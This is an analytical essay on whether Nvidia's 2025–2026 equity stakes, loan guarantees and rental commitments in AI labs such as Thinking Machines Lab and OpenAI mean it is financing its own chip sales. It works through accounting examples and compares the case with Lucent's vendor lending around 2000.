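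The deals differ most in how tightly the money is tied to the hardware. The Ohio guarantees have the clearest link, because OpenAI's site must host Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. In its report for the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) says the guarantees cover set portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia's account is more reliable than Dina's, which described a guarantee of the buildings' value, because the contract is Nvidia's own. At the other extreme, nobody has reported any condition attached to Nvidia's shares in Reflection.

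### How Nvidia accounts for a sale and a stake

Nvidia records a chip sale as revenue when control of the chips passes to the buyer, usually around delivery. The source of the buyer's money generally doesn't affect this, as long as Nvidia expects the buyer to pay.

Buying shares swaps cash for another asset, so it doesn't reduce Nvidia's profit. Nvidia values its shares in public companies at the market price. It mostly keeps private shares, such as those in OpenAI, at cost until there is a new price or it decides they have lost value. It reports gains and losses on both kinds of shares under "other income", below operating profit, and leaves them out of the adjusted earnings that many analysts follow.

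A new funding round can therefore give Nvidia a profit on its old shares. Suppose Nvidia put $100 million (an invented figure) into Thinking Machines Lab's seed round, which valued the lab at $12 billion post-money. If the lab had issued no other shares since, Nvidia's would be worth about $333 million at the new pre-money valuation of $40 billion, and it could record a gain of roughly $233 million without selling any. The gain would be smaller if the old shares carried weaker rights than the new ones. Nvidia would be supplying half the money in the round that justified the gain, so its auditors have good reason to care that Accel negotiated the price.

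A supplier that overpays for a customer's shares must subtract the excess from its revenue. That rule is harder to apply here because Thinking Machines rents the chips from a cloud company, which is Nvidia's customer.

### Following $2.5 billion

The example uses the earlier estimates for 100 megawatts of Vera Rubin: $4 billion for the systems, $1 billion for the building and power equipment, and $1.3 billion a year in rent. It also assumes the lab spends all of Nvidia's money on rent.

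1. Nvidia pays $2.5 billion for shares in the lab. Its cash falls and its investments rise by the same amount, with no effect on revenue or profit.
2. The lab signs a five-year contract to rent 100 megawatts, for a total of $6.5 billion.
3. The cloud company borrows against that contract and buys $4 billion of systems. Nvidia records $4 billion of revenue and, at a 75 percent gross margin, $3 billion of gross profit.
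4. The lab pays its rent with Nvidia's money, which lasts about 23 months. The rent goes to the cloud company and its lenders.

The sale is larger than the investment because lenders have paid for most of the purchase. In the table, the lab's shares triple in value if it thrives and become worthless if it fails after two years.

| Nvidia's result | The lab thrives | The lab fails |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the systems | $4 billion | $4 billion |
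| Gross profit from the systems | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Gain or loss on the shares | $5 billion gain | $2.5 billion loss |
| Gross profit plus gain or loss | $8 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the lab succeeds, revenue from its own customers will pay the rent from the 24th month on. Nvidia's money will have covered 38 percent of the five-year contract, and the arrangement will look like an ordinary investment in a growing customer.

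If Thinking Machines fails, Nvidia still comes out slightly ahead. The cloud company loses the last three years of rent, $3.9 billion, and has to find another tenant for aging machines. Nvidia keeps the revenue it recorded at the start. Its loss on the shares appears later and outside operating profit, which therefore includes the $3 billion profit on the sale but not the $2.5 billion loss. If Nvidia had also promised to rent the empty machines, it could lose $3.4 billion overall.

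All of this assumes that the investment caused the sale. If Nvidia could have sold the systems to someone else, the $2.5 billion would be only an investment in the lab's shares.

### How much Nvidia has invested

Nvidia valued its holdings in private companies at $47.9 billion on 26 July 2026, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). Between January and July it added $31 billion of private shares and raised the value of existing ones by $7.5 billion. It also removed $12.7 billion from the total, mainly because companies went public. Nvidia held another $47.7 billion of shares and related securities in public companies, which brought its combined holdings to about $96 billion, or 30 percent of its total assets.

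| Nvidia's investments | Amount | Revenue in the same period | Amount as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought, nine months to October 2025 | $4.95 billion | $147.8 billion | 3% |
| Shares bought, six months to July 2026 | $42.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 24% |
| Shares bought, three months to October 2026 | $15.7 billion | $115.8 billion | 14% |
| Shares bought, nine months to October 2026 | $58.1 billion | $293.6 billion | 20% |
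| Gains on shares, six months to July 2026 | $23.7 billion | $177.8 billion | 13% |

The gains are not part of revenue, but they made up about a sixth of Nvidia's profit before tax in those six months. Most were unrealized, and temporary restrictions prevented Nvidia from selling $36.9 billion of its public holdings. It had committed to invest another $25 billion, including $18 billion by the end of January 2027.

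Nvidia can afford this. As Osmonbekov noted, it spent slightly more, $61.2 billion, buying back its own shares over the nine months. But in June it also borrowed $25 billion for general purposes, so it is no longer paying for everything out of current profits.

### Why 20 percent is only a rough bound

The 20 percent probably overstates the share of its sales that Nvidia paid for directly with the cash it invested. Some of the money went to companies that don't buy chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that suppliers might need "assistance in terms of capital" to expand, and Nvidia also invests in funds that finance infrastructure. Developers spend only part of their money on chips.

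If half of the $58.1 billion went to chip users and half of that ended up as payment for Nvidia's chips, the payments would total $14.5 billion, or about 5 percent of revenue. Both halves are made up, but they show that the payments could be much smaller than the $58.1 billion. Companies may also spend this year's investment next year, or may now be spending last year's.

Nvidia's money may have helped bring about more than 20 percent of its sales. Reflection's two known rental contracts cover about $4.4 billion of hardware, 5.5 times what Nvidia invested in the company. If all of Nvidia's investments had the same effect, they would account for $320 billion of sales, which is impossible because it exceeds Nvidia's entire revenue for the nine months. Reflection therefore can't be typical, but a small investment can clearly support a much larger order. The 20 percent figure also omits guarantees,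 which can help a customer borrow before Nvidia has paid anything.

To work out how much of its own sales Nvidia is paying for, an outsider would need to know which orders customers would have placed without its support, and even Nvidia may not know that.

### The critics and the Lucent precedent

Two investors known for betting against overpriced companies made the best-known criticisms in November 2025. Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 American mortgage crisis, wrote that real end demand was tiny and that suppliers were funding almost all the customers. Jim Chanos, who bet against the energy company Enron before its collapse, said Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they could order its chips, and compared it with Lucent.

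Lucent, which AT&T spun off in 1996, made telephone and network equipment. In the late 1990s many new telecom companies wanted its equipment but couldn't afford it, so Lucent lent them the money. By late 2000 its loan commitments and guarantees for customers came to about $8 billion, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. It had agreed to lend as much as $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, which sold wireless connections to businesses.

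Then investors stopped funding telecom companies. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and Lucent set aside more than $2 billion that fiscal year for bad debts and customer loans. Lucent also lost future orders from the customers that failed, and the survivors could buy nearly new equipment cheaply from bankrupt companies. Its revenue fell by more than half in two years.

Lucent's sales looked healthy until the funding stopped, and this worries Nvidia's critics. In good years, demand funded by a supplier's loans or investments is hard to tell from ordinary demand. Estrada (2026) reported in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* that Kathryn Harrigan, a corporate strategy specialist at Columbia Business School, made this point about Nvidia in November 2026. Nvidia's support makes it harder to judge how many chips customers would buy without it.

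Success can also hide the problem for longer. Investors rewarded Nvidia's growth, which gave the company more cash and more reason to invest in customers. James Kisner, the analyst who called Nvidia "double exposed", told Osmonbekov that a real cynic could say the company was generating its own demand, though he also thought it had good reasons to keep investing. The Next Web described the Thinking Machines Lab deal as Nvidia buying its own demand and warned that the market had treated such circular deals as growth and ignored the risk.

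According to press reports that Estrada cites, Kress raised concerns inside Nvidia in the spring of 2026 about its backing of loans to AI startups that buy its chips. She questioned how Nvidia chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. Kress knows the contracts, which Burry and Chanos don't, so her doubts deserve more weight than theirs. Her concerns were about loan guarantees, though, and nobody has reported that she objected to Nvidia's share purchases.

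The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, has reportedly begun investigating Nvidia's accounting, but this adds little to the critics' case so far. The inquiry is at an early stage, may end without charges and has no publicly known focus, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). It could concern something unrelated to the investments, such as how Nvidia reports its sales by country.

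### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answered the 2025 critics that same month in a memo to Wall Street analysts, which soon reached the press. It said that, unlike Lucent, it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. It said its investments were small compared with its sales, and its customers paid in about 53 days on average, rather than over several years. It also said the companies it invested in raised most of their money from others and earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia.

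Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed the criticism again in January 2026, when Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares. He argued that it was ridiculous to call the investment circular because it was a small part of what CoreWeave would have to raise. By August he was also stressing that a single lab had driven demand a year earlier but no longer did.

The argument that Nvidia's share purchases are small relative to its revenue is weaker now than when the memo was written. The purchases equalled about 3 percent of revenue in the nine months before the memo, but 20 percent a year later.

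Nvidia's recent statements are more careful. Kress, who was interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, told analysts on 17 November 2026 that the company would be "disciplined and selective in our support" for customers. But Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, Estrada reported, and Kress is again only finance chief. Nvidia made the generous deals under Huang, so it is uncertain how much of this caution will last.

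### Whether the end demand is real

Lucent's borrowers had built networks that too few people paid to use. The equivalent question for Nvidia is whether people pay enough for AI to cover the cost of its chips.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and OpenAI's had reached $50 billion by the end of September. Together, that $115 billion is about 27 percent of Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue of $430 billion in the October quarter. But a chip can work for several years, so it is fairer to compare the labs' revenue with the yearly rent for chips. If each gigawatt of chips brings Nvidia $40 billion in sales and rents for $13 billion a year, one year of Nvidia's sales at this pace would add about $140 billion to the world's annual rent bill for AI chips.

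The two labs could not pay that alone, and each further year of sales would add as much again. But Meta and Google use many of their chips to sell advertising, and thousands of other companies rent chips. The labs' revenue is also growing fast. Anthropic's was only about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025.

Burry's claim of tiny end demand was therefore more plausible when he made it than it is now. Demand is real and large, but it must keep growing quickly to justify the chips Nvidia is already selling. Thinking Machines Lab is in a much weaker position than the leaders, with revenue far too low to cover its planned rent.

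### Who else is investing

Another test is whether investors who don't sell chips are buying the same shares. The table shows Nvidia's portion of the new money in four fundraisings. CoreWeave isn't comparable because it raises most of its money through loans.

| Fundraising | New money | Nvidia's part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $119.5 billion | 8% |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | $122 billion | 25% |
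| Reflection AI, October 2025 | $2 billion | Up to 40% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, as reported | $5 billion | About 50% |

Nvidia says these companies raise most of their money elsewhere. That is true of Anthropic and OpenAI, and probably of Reflection, but it would be doubtful for Thinking Machines Lab in this round. Nvidia's share of the funding is largest at the two smallest companies, which have the least revenue and the fewest other ways to pay for chips.

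Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank invested $110 billion in OpenAI's round, 90 percent of the total, and each sells OpenAI something or owns a business that does. The round is therefore weak evidence of what independent investors would pay, although the 90 percent figure overstates the problem because SoftBank invests mainly for a return.

Anthropic passes the test more easily, because the public bought more than $90 billion of its shares at the price Nvidia paid. Thinking Machines Lab falls between the two, because Accel sells no chips but Nvidia would provide half of the round.

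### Shares compared with loans

The strongest part of Nvidia's defence is that it mostly buys shares in its customers, while Lucent mostly lent them money. A customer has to repay a loan on schedule even when business is bad, so Lucent's loans could push a struggling customer into bankruptcy. A customer never has to repay money it received for shares. Lucent also had not really been paid for equipment bought with its own loans, so it could lose the price of that equipment if the customer failed. Nvidia usually receives cash for its chips soon after delivery, often from a third company.

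Shares are riskier than loans if a customer goes bankrupt, but Nvidia can't lose more than it paid for them. For most of these companies, that amount is less than Nvidia's gross profit on the chips it sells them.

But Nvidia has added support that looks more like Lucent's, which makes the 2025 memo's distinction between the two companies much less clear. Nvidia's guarantees of up to $118 billion equal about 25% of its annual revenue at the October quarter's pace, the same proportion as Lucent's loans and guarantees in 2000. The comparison is a little unfair to Nvidia, because most of its guarantees take effect only as the Ohio campus opens, from 2028, and end if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating, whereas Lucent had already lent some of its money.

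Nvidia has also committed to rent capacity from neoclouds, for $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October. A neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more, so Nvidia is likely to be left with the machines nobody else wants. Nvidia has signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expects to hand over to other companies. If those companies back out, it will have to find another use for the buildings.

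Customers are taking slightly longer to pay, too. Unpaid bills are called receivables, and dividing them by revenue gives the average time to payment:

receivables ÷ quarterly revenue × 91 days = $63.1 billion ÷ $96.2 billion × 91 ≈ 60 days

That figure is for July 2026, and the figure in the memo was 53 days. Nvidia gives some customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres. Hudson Labs' *nvidia q2 2027 earnings* attributes the rise in receivables to these longer terms. Nvidia says it offers them only to customers with investment-grade credit ratings, so this is safer than Lucent's lending. A young lab like Thinking Machines would not have such a rating. Other customers are so eager for chips that they pay in advance. Nvidia received $15.6 billion this way in the six months to July, which suggests that it does not have to finance most of its buyers.

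### Whether sales depend on a few buyers

Lucent's losses would have mattered less if its weak customers had been a small part of its business. Nvidia seems to depend less on individual buyers than it did. According to Hudson Labs, one customer accounted for more than 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, at 16 percent, compared with two a year earlier, at 23 and 16 percent.

However, these are mostly direct customers. If two server makers supply sites for OpenAI, Nvidia's accounts will list two customers, but both could lose orders at once if OpenAI ran out of money. The receivables also look more concentrated than the revenue, since five customers owed 70 percent of them in July.

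According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises grew 195 percent in the year to the October quarter, while sales to the largest clouds and internet companies grew about 71 percent. The faster-growing group accounted for 56 percent of the increase in data-centre revenue. It includes the neoclouds that Nvidia supports with shares, guarantees and promises to rent, but also many companies that pay for their chips without help. Nvidia doesn't publish how much revenue comes from each.

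Even if Nvidia had lost all sales in this category, it would still have sold $60.1 billion to the largest companies that quarter. Most of them have large profits from other businesses. This revenue isn't completely safe either, because some of their orders serve OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is a much stronger base than Lucent had. Huang's argument that demand now comes from many labs is less convincing. Having more labs as customers reduces the risk only if they are unlikely to fail together, and labs that rely on the same investors could all run short of money in the same year.

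On this evidence, Nvidia isn't paying for most of its sales. But it seems to be paying for a growing share of sales to its weaker customers, who are the most likely to stop buying in a slump.

### Accel's price and Nvidia's half

Accel's reported role makes it less likely that Nvidia is overpaying for Thinking Machines Lab's shares to win chip orders. Even at a fair price, though, Nvidia could be paying for its own sales if the lab couldn't afford as much compute without its investment. If Accel and others would have supplied the full $5 billion at the same price, Nvidia's money only replaces theirs, and the lab orders the same number of chips. If they wouldn't have, the lab would have up to $2.5 billion less to spend without Nvidia and would have to order fewer chips. The lab's earlier failure to raise money suggests that other investors' interest is limited, although it was asking for a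 higher price then.

The first year's rent on 100 megawatts would be $1.3 billion. As a rough calculation, suppose the lab puts all its revenue towards the rent and pays the rest from the new round, half of which comes from Nvidia. Nvidia's money would then pay for half of the rent not covered by revenue.

| The lab's annual revenue | Rent paid from the round | Nvidia's part of the rent |
|---|---|---|
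| $100 million | $1.2 billion | $600 million, or 46% |
| $500 million | $800 million | $400 million, or 31% |

The lab must also pay salaries and other bills, which would leave less revenue for rent and probably make Nvidia's share of the rent somewhat higher. By this measure the deal would be substantially circular, because Nvidia would cover between a third and a half of what the lab pays to use Nvidia's systems.

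Any sales the investment funded would also be too small to matter much to Nvidia's results. If the lab spent the whole $2.5 billion on renting computing power, about $1.5 billion would go towards the price of Nvidia's systems, which is a little more than Nvidia's revenue for one day.
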